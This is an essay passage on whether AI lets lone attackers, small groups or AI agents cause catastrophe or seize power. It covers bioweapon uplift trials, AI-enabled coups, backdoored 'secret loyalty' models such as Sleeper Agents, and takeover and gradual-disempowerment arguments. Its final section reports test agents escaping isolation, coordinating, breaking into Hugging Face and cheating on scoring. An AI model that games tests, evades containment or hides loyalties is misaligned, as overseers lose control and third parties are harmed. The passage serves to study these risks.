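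He applies the same reasoning to the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and by his figures the bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or about one to three deaths for each person involved. But this ratio counts everyone who helped build the bombs, and a crew of only twelve dropped the one on Hiroshima. The need for many people protects us while a weapon is being developed, but much less once it exists and a few people can use it.

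A contagious disease is a bigger problem for Kelly's rule, because people who catch it pass it on without having joined the plot. Kelly doubts that one person could make such a weapon, since the science is hard and testing the weapon without help is harder. He accepts that AI might one day replace the helpers a lone attacker would need, but expects society to use equally capable AI to detect and block the attempt. That defence may work against hacking, but Amodei thinks defenders are at a disadvantage in biology, because an agent spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment require organising millions of people quickly.

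Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that the success of a bioweapons programme depends on how people organise and manage the work, and on the social environment around it. These factors held back South Africa's programme and Aum's much as they did larger ones. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because people who must hide their work can't easily learn from one another. Her later book of the same name, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), concludes that developing bioweapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however much a programme spends.

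Much of what a laboratory knows is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by practice and by working beside others, and can't fully write down. According to the reader's summary *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book treats this as the main obstacle to making biological weapons. The need for tacit knowledge explains why not every reader of a published method can immediately carry it out. George Mason University (2024) reports her view that AI does not remove the obstacle, because new tools require new expertise.

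Her evidence about organisations is strong, but it mostly comes from programmes that ended long before anyone could ask an AI model about a failed experiment. Amodei worries that a model could act like technical support and help a novice work out what went wrong. We can test whether a model can replace an experienced colleague, but we can't settle the question from her historical cases.

Even if AI helps, it may help with only some parts of the work. FJehn describes a 2020 model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson that treats a biological attack as a chain of steps, including having the idea, developing it, avoiding capture and reaching a global scale. An attacker must succeed at every step. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that powerful actors are a greater danger than loners, although loners are far more numerous.

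If an attack has five independent steps, a loner with a 10 percent chance of success at each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing them all. A well-equipped laboratory with an 80 percent chance at each completes them about 33 percent of the time, so it would take roughly 33,000 loners to match one equally willing laboratory. If AI tripled the loner's chance at every step, the chance of completing all five would rise 243-fold. But if the loner had no chance at one step, help with the other four would make no difference.

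### Rees and Pinker's bet

Rees offered to bet on his prediction, and in 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker accepted, with $400 going to charity. According to the Long Now Foundation's *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020* (2020), Rees would win if a "bioterror or bioerror" led to a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020.

Pinker's argument relied on much the same multiplication as the formula above: few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. He also thought people overrate such dangers because pessimists seem responsible and optimists seem naive. Rees replied that many years of steady improvement can't reassure us about a rare event that could wipe out the gains.

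Covid-19 caused far more than a million casualties, but the terms of the bet excluded natural pandemics. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, written with Pinker, Rees (2021) explains that most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would make Pinker the winner. Neither man felt able to rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, so they agreed to wait for better evidence. In June 2021 they said they might never be able to settle the bet. The science writer Matt Ridley (2020) had expected Rees to pay, but thought this would probably be the wrong result.

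Neither outcome of the bet would settle how dangerous lone attackers are. If the virus leaked, the cause was an accident at a large state-backed institute, not an attack by one of the lone individuals Rees feared. That would support his warning about error but would not affect his warning about terror. If the virus did not leak, Pinker won, but four years without such a disaster are weak evidence of safety. If the risk were 2 percent each year, there would be a 92 percent chance of no such disaster in four years, but a 64 percent chance of at least one in fifty years.

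### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on whether AI enables more people to make biological weapons comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the filters that block dangerous biological answers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

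The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

AI may still have helped a little. In growing cells, one of the three central tasks, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further in almost every task, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues combined the results after the trial and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

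The trial was too small for the main result to be very informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It was therefore likely to show no significant difference even if AI helped quite a lot.

Some of the other results support Ouagrham-Gormley. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches things that text does not. The models often gave wrong advice on one of the harder tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. But more than half of the group without AI also managed that task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.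 Novices can evidently pick up some of this knowledge without a teacher.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find materials, hide from the police or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker could take years. They also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access to it never uploaded a picture of their work.

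The models have also improved since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do. The result shows that AI was not turning large numbers of novices into virologists in mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI could do a year later.

Amodei is more worried. He writes that, by Anthropic's measurements, models in mid-2025 may already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Doubling is within the range Hong and colleagues found, and tripling is just outside it, though Anthropic and Hong's team may not have measured the same thing. In early 2026 he thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree in a field other than biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

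Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do, but it also benefits when people believe those models are powerful. However, its filters for answers about biological weapons account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as advertising. The estimate could still be wrong, and a trial in which outsiders judged the results would be better evidence.

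### Precautions for experts and for novices

Bostrom thinks only constant surveillance of everyone in the world could protect civilisation from every possible black ball. That would be a dangerous power to give any government, and Amodei worries more about states and other large organisations using AI to seize or keep power than about lone killers. Both men also propose much narrower measures, which affect different parts of the formula.

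Background checks and monitoring in high-risk laboratories apply to people who are already able to carry out a biological attack. They might have caught Ivins, who had the skill and access before he apparently developed a motive. AI companies' filters are meant to keep the number of such people small, but they work only if every company with a capable model uses them, and Amodei fears that competition will tempt some companies to skip them to save money. He also wants the law to require firms that make DNA to check their orders, which would stop some people the filters miss. Better vaccines and early detection would help against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

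## Whether AI lets a few people rule without many helpers

A lone killer needs to succeed only once, but a ruler needs helpers to collect taxes, guard borders and arrest opponents year after year. Several researchers argue that AI could soon do the helpers' work, which would remove one of the oldest limits on tyranny.

### Why tyrants need other people

In the mid-sixteenth century a young Frenchman, Étienne de La Boétie, asked how one man, often a feeble one, could dominate a whole nation. His *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* answers that a tyrant has only the power people give him, so they could end his rule without fighting if they stopped serving him. He thought they seldom do because people at each level below the tyrant gain enough from his rule to help keep everyone else in line. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his profits. Those six have six hundred under them, and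 the six hundred have six thousand, whom they put in charge of provinces and money.

David Hume argued in a 1741 essay that a tyrant can force his unarmed subjects to obey him, but needs his armed guards to follow him willingly. His examples were the sultan of Egypt and the emperor of Rome.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues formalized this idea as *selectorate theory* in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone with some part in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be millions of party members and the winning coalition a few hundred officials and officers.

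A leader can reward the coalition with private payments or with public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone. If the leader has to choose one or the other, public goods are the better buy when

*coalition size > money available ÷ value of the public good to each person*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler can spend $1 billion either on a water system worth $5,000 to each citizen or on cash for a coalition. Members of a coalition of a million would get only $1,000 each, so they would prefer the water system. Members of a coalition of 1,000 would get $1 million each and prefer the cash. The two options are worth the same to members of a coalition of 200,000, who would get $5,000 each.

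The theory also explains why helpers are most loyal when they are easy to replace. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from a million people, a supporter who helps to overthrow him may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition.

The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the original tests had not properly separated the size of the coalition from democracy in general, and that many of the results no longer held after a correction. But the reasoning about incentives does not depend on those tests, and it suggests that AI could matter long before it replaces every helper. If machines reduced the number of helpers a ruler needed from 1,000 to ten, he could pay each of them a hundred times as much with the same money.

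### August 1991

On 18 August 1991 opponents of the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, confined him to his holiday house in Crimea. They wanted to stop a treaty that would have given much of Moscow's power to the Soviet republics. The eight members of their emergency committee included defence minister Dmitry Yazov, KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov and the interior minister. Formally, these men commanded all the country's soldiers and police.

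The next day they sent tanks and several thousand soldiers into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha Group, an elite commando unit, had surrounded the country house of Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, but let him leave. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike. A few tank crews sided with him, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building.

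The committee planned to storm it on the night of 20 August. Officers who had looked at the crowd warned that an attack would kill a great many people. The commanders of Alpha and of another KGB unit opposed the assault, and their men did not attack. In the morning Yazov ordered the army out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

This is probably the clearest modern example of La Boétie's argument, though the officers who refused had good reason to exaggerate afterwards how firmly they had done so. Their superiors, Kryuchkov and Yazov, also hesitated over the attack, and it is unclear whether anyone gave a final order. Replacing the commandos with obedient machines would have removed the doubts of the men sent to attack, but Yazov would still have had his own.

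A refusal also has to spread before it can stop anything, and whether it spreads depends on how many others are ready to follow, as with Granovetter's rioters. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army put him on trial, another officer took over, and the troops went in.

### How AI might remove the limit

"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" makes the fullest case that AI could remove this limit. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the report for Forethought, a research organisation, in April 2025 (title as given in AXRP's *46* (2025), an interview with Davidson). They forecast the effects of AI that outperforms people at most of the work of running a state or an army, and describe three ways such systems could help a small group seize power.

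A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd because they have sworn to defend the constitution or have relatives in it, whereas an AI system follows whatever its makers and operators have built into it. The ruler might not need to automate the whole army. Coups have often succeeded with few troops because the other units stayed in their barracks.

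**Secret loyalties.** Someone who controls how an AI system is trained could make it secretly serve one person. It would behave normally in tests and act on this loyalty only after the armed forces had come to depend on the system. If AI systems by then did most of the work of building new ones, they could pass the loyalty on to their successors.

**Exclusive access.** A few people might control the only AI systems with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. They could then run thousands of copies while everyone else had only weaker systems or human experts.

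The report names heads of state, senior officials and the leaders of AI companies as best placed to do this. A president could more easily replace staff, while a company's leader could more easily plant a secret loyalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which makes a similar argument, adds foreign enemies. A successful cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas a bomb would only destroy its equipment.

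Experiments offer some support for the idea of secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. In a later Anthropic experiment, four teams tried to find a hidden aim that colleagues had given a model. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. These results show that a model can have hidden behaviour, and that outside inspectors may miss it unless companies give them a lot of access. Neither experiment shows that anyone could plant a loyalty complex enough for use in a coup.

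Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI companies forbid their systems to help with coups, have those systems audited for secret loyalties, and share the most powerful capabilities with several independent parties. They also want governments to oversee the leading AI projects and to buy the AI for essential services and armed forces from more than one supplier.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each supplier has a 5 percent chance of selling systems with a secret loyalty. With a single supplier, the entire force has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. With four equal suppliers, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one is compromised, but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that three or more are. Using four suppliers is a good tradeoff if the uncompromised machines would resist a coup, and a worse one if they would do nothing until ordered. The four-supplier figures hold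 only if the suppliers are independent, which they would not be if they all built on the same underlying model.

### An obedient machine and a fanatical ruler

Much AI safety research aims to make systems do what their users want. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) points out that this will not help if the user is a fanatic, since an AI that served Stalin would be unlikely to produce a good society. The paper argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AI rather than from AI that disobeys everyone. Its reason is that a fanatic may want to make enemies suffer and entrench his own beliefs permanently, whereas a disobedient system might be indifferent to people.

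A survey asked 1,084 people about extreme punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11 and 14 percent agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people for ever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer, and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the share was between 19 and 25 percent. With perhaps 180 people in each country, the national figures could easily be off by five points or so, and endorsing hell in a questionnaire has no consequences. Still, the survey suggests that the wish for endless punishment is common enough for some future ruler to have it.

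The sharp fall in killing after Stalin and Mao died supports the argument about permanence. If machines kept carrying out a dead ruler's instructions, his successors might be unable to change course. But the comparison with disobedient AI depends on guesses about what goals such AI would have and how fanatical its likely owners would be, and nobody has good evidence for either.

A ruler might also wrongly believe that his AI was obedient. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a plotter who trusted AI to seize power for him could not easily use people to keep the AI in check. He would make it easier for a system with aims of its own to take power instead.

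### The people a ruler would still need

Military machines need people to fuel, arm and repair them. In an old forum discussion, *It would allow a small number of people*, one commenter pointed out that a Predator drone needed a larger crew than a fighter aircraft. Another had suggested that whoever commanded the drones could use them to threaten the crews, but the first replied that the crews would have to prepare the machines that were supposed to shoot them. The threat would have to come from another base, whose crews would also have to obey. The commander would still depend on a chain of helpers like the one La Boétie described, made up of mechanics instead of courtiers.

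The objection is weaker now that many armed drones are cheap and simple. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) says that machine learning already lets weapons replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, which makes it politically easier to go to war. But fighting an army with drones is different from controlling a city, where police have to search homes, guard prisoners and tell rebels from passers-by.

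How many helpers a group needs also depends on whether it wants to seize power or keep it. Stocks of fuel, ammunition and spare parts might last for the few days that a coup takes. To rule for years, the group would need mines, power stations and chip factories, some of them in other countries. Until robots can run all of these, many people will be able to stop the machines by refusing to work. Partial automation may even give some workers more leverage, because if machines do nine out of ten essential jobs, those jobs are useless without the people who do the tenth. But a ruler could afford to pay those people very well and would have fewer of them to watch.

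According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), autocrats stay in power through force, but also by buying off potential opponents and trying to look legitimate, and they often manipulate information because it is cheaper than open repression. AI can already help with much of this. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how surveillance lets governments target punishments and rewards more precisely and at lower cost. A state that knows exactly who is organising a strike needs fewer policemen to stop it. This part of the argument is based on how governments behave now, but it shows only that technology makes helpers more productive, not that it makes them unnecessary.

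### Citizens whom the state no longer needs

A government also depends on people who never take its orders, because their work pays for it. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI use, compares a future state funded by AI revenue with countries funded by oil. It argues that a government loses its reason to look after its citizens if it no longer needs their labour.

The paper counts Saudi Arabia and Oman among such countries and overstates the comparison when it says that most people in them live in abject poverty. Both states spend heavily on their citizens, partly to discourage dissent. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil states are reasonable evidence that a ruler who does not depend on taxpayers can delay sharing power. But their rulers still need human soldiers and police, so oil states can't show what would happen if a government needed neither.

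*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Their governments would have to control autonomous systems that can break the law and cannot be deterred by threats of punishment. They would also face growing numbers of citizens who had lost their jobs and had little reason to support the regime. These are real difficulties, but angry citizens can bring down a government only if its forces hesitate or are too weak, so mass unemployment alone would not bring down a regime whose machines did fire on crowds.

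### Automated officials

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme used software in place of clerks to reclaim welfare payments. The system estimated people's income by averaging annual figures, and the government presumed they owed money unless they could prove otherwise. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year, but the system could send that many letters in a week.

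*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) uses the scheme to argue that the main danger of AI in government is a ruler who stays in power but loses control of the state, rather than a coup. This can happen because automated systems determine what information reaches the ruler. According to the paper, the software made it practically impossible for poor people to challenge their debts and kept the cabinet from noticing their suffering, so the policy lasted long after complaints would have overwhelmed a human bureaucracy.

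That last claim is hard to test. The royal commission that investigated the scheme also found that a minister had allowed the cabinet to be misled before it began, so the software was not the only reason ministers were misinformed. But a few people could clearly do far more harm once they no longer needed a clerk to look at each case. Judges could still stop them, and the government gave up the method in 2019 after a court challenge and later repaid the money.

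It is unclear whether institutions can adapt in this way more generally. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI could strengthen them by improving record keeping and reducing corruption, and that much depends on whether it helps human overseers or replaces them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and his co-authors answer that the plotters would replace or deceive the people who do the correcting. This part of their case has the least evidence behind it, because no state has yet handed its courts, police and army over to machines.

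### Who controls the strongest systems

Of the possible mechanisms, exclusive access has come closest to happening. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit security flaws on its own, was too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems first.

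*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post written soon afterwards, calls this a sensible precaution. It also points out that one company was deciding, by its own criteria, who could defend themselves against a powerful new tool. The post argues that with such a model, a group would need fewer people to disrupt a country's computer networks at a critical moment.

The post predicts that rival companies will catch up quickly. This would end any one company's monopoly and give defenders better tools, but it would also let more groups attempt the same disruption. Rivals are good protection against someone who needs to stay ahead for years, but someone who needs a lead for only a week could act before they catch up. Forethought's report warns that AI able to improve itself could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one, in which case rivals might catch up too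 late to stop the leader.

Leaders of AI companies still depend on their staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The employees overruled the board, which had formal authority, although they used their power to restore a leader rather than to restrain one. The same threat would be much less effective in a company where AI did most of the research.

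### Machines that refuse

If machines replace soldiers, their makers could try to make them able to refuse orders, as soldiers can. *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the document compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

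This rule is meant to restore the limit that La Boétie described, but the company that wrote it also trains the model and can change both. Lawfare objects to the name "constitution" for a similar reason, since a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and this document does not set out to do that. A published rule also doesn't protect against a secretly planted loyalty. *Open problems with Claude’s constitution* argues instead that the document focuses so much on concentrated power that it neglects the dangers of states too weak to act or cooperate.

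Armies may not want weapons that can refuse orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* calls them a non-starter, because commanders want machines that extend their will. Even countries that expect their soldiers to refuse unlawful orders would probably balk at a weapon that did the same. They have a good reason, since judging whether an attack is lawful is difficult and nobody can hold a machine responsible for getting it wrong.

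The alternative is to keep people in positions where their refusal would matter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience, and questions whether anyone should build such systems if they can't. Competition makes this hard to sustain, because people who can refuse an order also slow down lawful ones, and a government that fears a faster enemy will be tempted to remove them.

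## Whether an artificial agent could be a decisive actor

A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with machines still needs the machines to obey. Some researchers expect *artificial agents*, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps of their own choosing, to become capable enough to take power from everyone, including their owners. Critics reply, much as Spencer did to Carlyle, that a gifted individual can do little without what a society provides.

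### Genius, numbers and speed

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any person. Holden Karnofsky summarizes the book's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. Such a system could design a better version of itself, break into computers around the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and develop weapons that defeat armies. The ability to improve itself matters most, because it would make the system better at all the others.

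In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow modern AI rather than design it, so they can't choose its goals precisely, and that a superhuman system with the wrong goals would take the resources people need to live. They don't claim to know how it would win, but they compare the conflict to a chess game against a far stronger opponent, in which a player can't predict the moves but can predict the result.

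The chess comparison is fair only if both sides start with similar pieces. A grandmaster with only a king and a pawn may well lose to a beginner with a full set. An AI system's starting resources are a separate question from its intelligence.

Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity even if no system were cleverer than a capable person. His argument relies on the fact that training a large AI model takes far more computing than running it. Once developers finish the training, they can use the same computers to run copies:

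*copies that can work for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year*

Suppose training an AI system takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy performs 10¹⁴ a second. One copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ calculations in a year, so the developer could use the same amount of computing to run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate, for a human-level system built around 2036, is several hundred million. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers.

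Continuous work and faster thinking would add to the advantage. A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times a normal working week. If it also thinks ten times as fast as a person, it does the work of about forty people. Cortés had to recruit his army from the Aztecs' enemies, whereas an AI system with enough computers could run more copies of itself.

These figures depend heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If a copy needed a hundred times as much, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million. The argument also assumes that the copies act together against people. Karnofsky sets aside why they would and asks only what would happen if they did. If only one in 10,000 of the 300 million copies turned against its owners, there would be 30,000 rebels, about as many as a large company employs, and the other copies could help catch them.

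He expects that a large population of hostile AI systems could protect itself from being switched off, for instance by recruiting human allies. He also doubts that spreading AI among many companies and governments would help, since the systems might side with one another. Such cooperation is possible, but it is a further assumption, and the argument depends on it more than on the systems being exceptionally intelligent.

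### What a society adds

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that individual cleverness is why humans rule the planet. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to the discoveries other people have accumulated, and to trading and communicating with them.

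Grace infers that a machine somewhat cleverer than a person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. Even with a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a huge workforce several years. Intelligence does not bring individuals much power either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

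A person's power also depends on rights, money, a job and other people's trust. Grace thinks people might withhold these from AI systems. A system that cannot own property and whose wages go to its owner may do brilliant work without gaining any power. People may also prefer a less capable human to a machine whose aims they cannot check.

Grace herself says that some of this does not carry over well to AI. A model can absorb much of humanity's written knowledge, and she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at using it and at coordinating. Her comparison with Alice works best against a single isolated genius and is much weaker against Karnofsky's millions of copies, which could share discoveries and would amount to a society themselves. Grace accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over the world, and says that how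 much such labour there will be is an empirical question.

Faster thinking also can't speed up every part of a project. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow or ships to arrive, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project at most five times faster. A group of AI systems that needed new factories or weapons would face many such delays, but one that could achieve its goals through existing computer networks would face few.

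Grace also questions whether an AI would have a motive to take over the world. Doing so would be hard and take a lot of resources, and it would be an absurd way to pursue almost any human goal. An AI system trained to make one shop profitable may behave like a good shop manager and never consider anything larger. To be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky and Soares fear, it would need aims that were both badly wrong and best served by getting rid of human control.

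Grace also points out that much of the case for AI catastrophe applies to corporations. A large corporation can do things no individual can, pursues goals that differ from the public's, and seeks power, but we do not usually expect one to destroy humanity. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse, leak documents or resign. Grace anticipates this and says the case for AI catastrophe must then rest explicitly on that difference. It can do so only for systems that no longer depend on human staff.

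*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work already deals with Grace's objections, or that they disappear if the argument for AI x-risk is stated slightly differently. Grace considers the danger a reasonable concern and objects mainly to treating it as overwhelmingly likely.

### Intelligence without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power more sharply. In their 2025 essay, they describe power as the ability to change one's surroundings and argue that people gained it through technology rather than better brains. They conclude that society should concentrate on limiting what AI systems can do without permission, however intelligent the systems are. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the same work, Narayanan also distinguishes between inventing a method, turning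 it into products, and getting people to use them. A model's test scores are evidence about the first stage, but its effects on the world depend on the other two, which usually take much longer.

A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the paper it answers moves too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles past technologies. The criticism is fair, since something new in kind can also spread slowly. But slow adoption would still give people time to notice trouble and withdraw permissions, even if AI is unlike anything before it.

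Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Bales (2025) writes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that text written by AI had become roughly as persuasive as text written by people by early 2025.

Later models may be more persuasive, so this does not settle whether the prediction is right. Persuasion matters because a system that could recruit helpers by talking to them would need less equipment of its own. Success in an experiment would not show that a system could recruit helpers, because researchers supply the audience. Hitler was famous for his speeches, yet his rallies had little measurable effect on votes. Getting an officer to join a coup is also much harder than changing someone's opinion, because the officer risks his life and has colleagues who may talk him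 out of it.

### Harm that nobody chooses

Both sides have so far assumed that some actor has to take power. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who study the politics of AI, proposed looking for *structural* risks as well as misuse and accidents. Bales uses their distinction and describes structural harm as the result of many agents' actions and gradual changes, not of a single agent or event. Germany's war plans in 1914, which tied any war with Russia to an invasion of France, are an earlier example.

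Bales assumes that no state, company or machine comes to dominate the world, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. He thinks a catastrophe would still be possible if AI caused several kinds of harm and these made one another worse. An epidemic, for example, kills more people if false reports have already made the public distrust doctors. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so we can't judge from his paper how likely it is.

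*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific account of how people could lose control without any machine trying to take it.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without human workers. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour.
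2. Companies replace workers, and later managers, with AI that is cheaper and faster. Those that refuse lose business to those that do not. People also stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take.
3. As people earn less, their wishes have less influence on what the economy produces. Total output may keep growing, which makes the change easy to miss.
4. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI rather than from wages, and need fewer human soldiers and officials, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
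5. AI makes and spreads more of the culture. Ideas that ruined their followers used to die out along with the communities that held them, but machines could keep spreading such ideas.
6. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Rich companies lobby against regulation, for example, and if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on a government that no longer depends on them.
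7. Eventually people cannot command enough resources to protect themselves, and perhaps not enough to feed themselves.

Wages may be a poor warning sign. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation begins, because machines make the remaining human work more valuable, and then collapse before machines can do every job.

The competition in the second step can change a whole economy even if most firms never change their policy. If firms run by AI grow by 20 percent a year and firms run by people grow by 5 percent, and the AI firms start with a tenth of the economy, they will have about 30 percent of it after ten years and 76 percent after twenty-five. No one needs to want this outcome, and a single company that refused to take part would hardly affect it because, in Engels's terms, a substitute is always available.

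But a tax that removed the AI firms' advantage in growth would keep their share at 10 percent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts like this one for including only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs and influence usually organise, strike, vote and sometimes fight, and he finds it implausible that whole societies would slide into disaster without serious opposition. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can choose whether to go through.

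Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would be hard to sustain, because the pressure comes from the economy, the state and culture at once, and because a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. Jedlička is right that they understate conflict, but conflict would not necessarily make the outcome safer. He expects some of the worst disruption to come from people's anticipation of powerful AI, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making everyone withdraw their money. A government that expected a rival to gain an unbeatable AI might also strike first, as German generals wanted to against Russia in 1914.

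The last step of the argument, from lost influence to mass death, is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing influence while staying comfortable from being unable to meet basic needs. Only the second would kill large numbers of people, and it would require governments and owners to let it happen while they could still prevent it. A structural explanation of such a disaster would therefore still have to explain many human decisions.

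### Seven hundred agents and one company

Until recently, people had to argue about artificial agents almost entirely from theory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in.

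OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

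The agents had the narrow motive of getting a passing score. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to pass anyway. The investigators found that most were trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had relayed OpenAI's early account that they were trying to steal the answers. By then the agents hardly needed the answers because, according to Greenblatt (2026), they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test within four hours.

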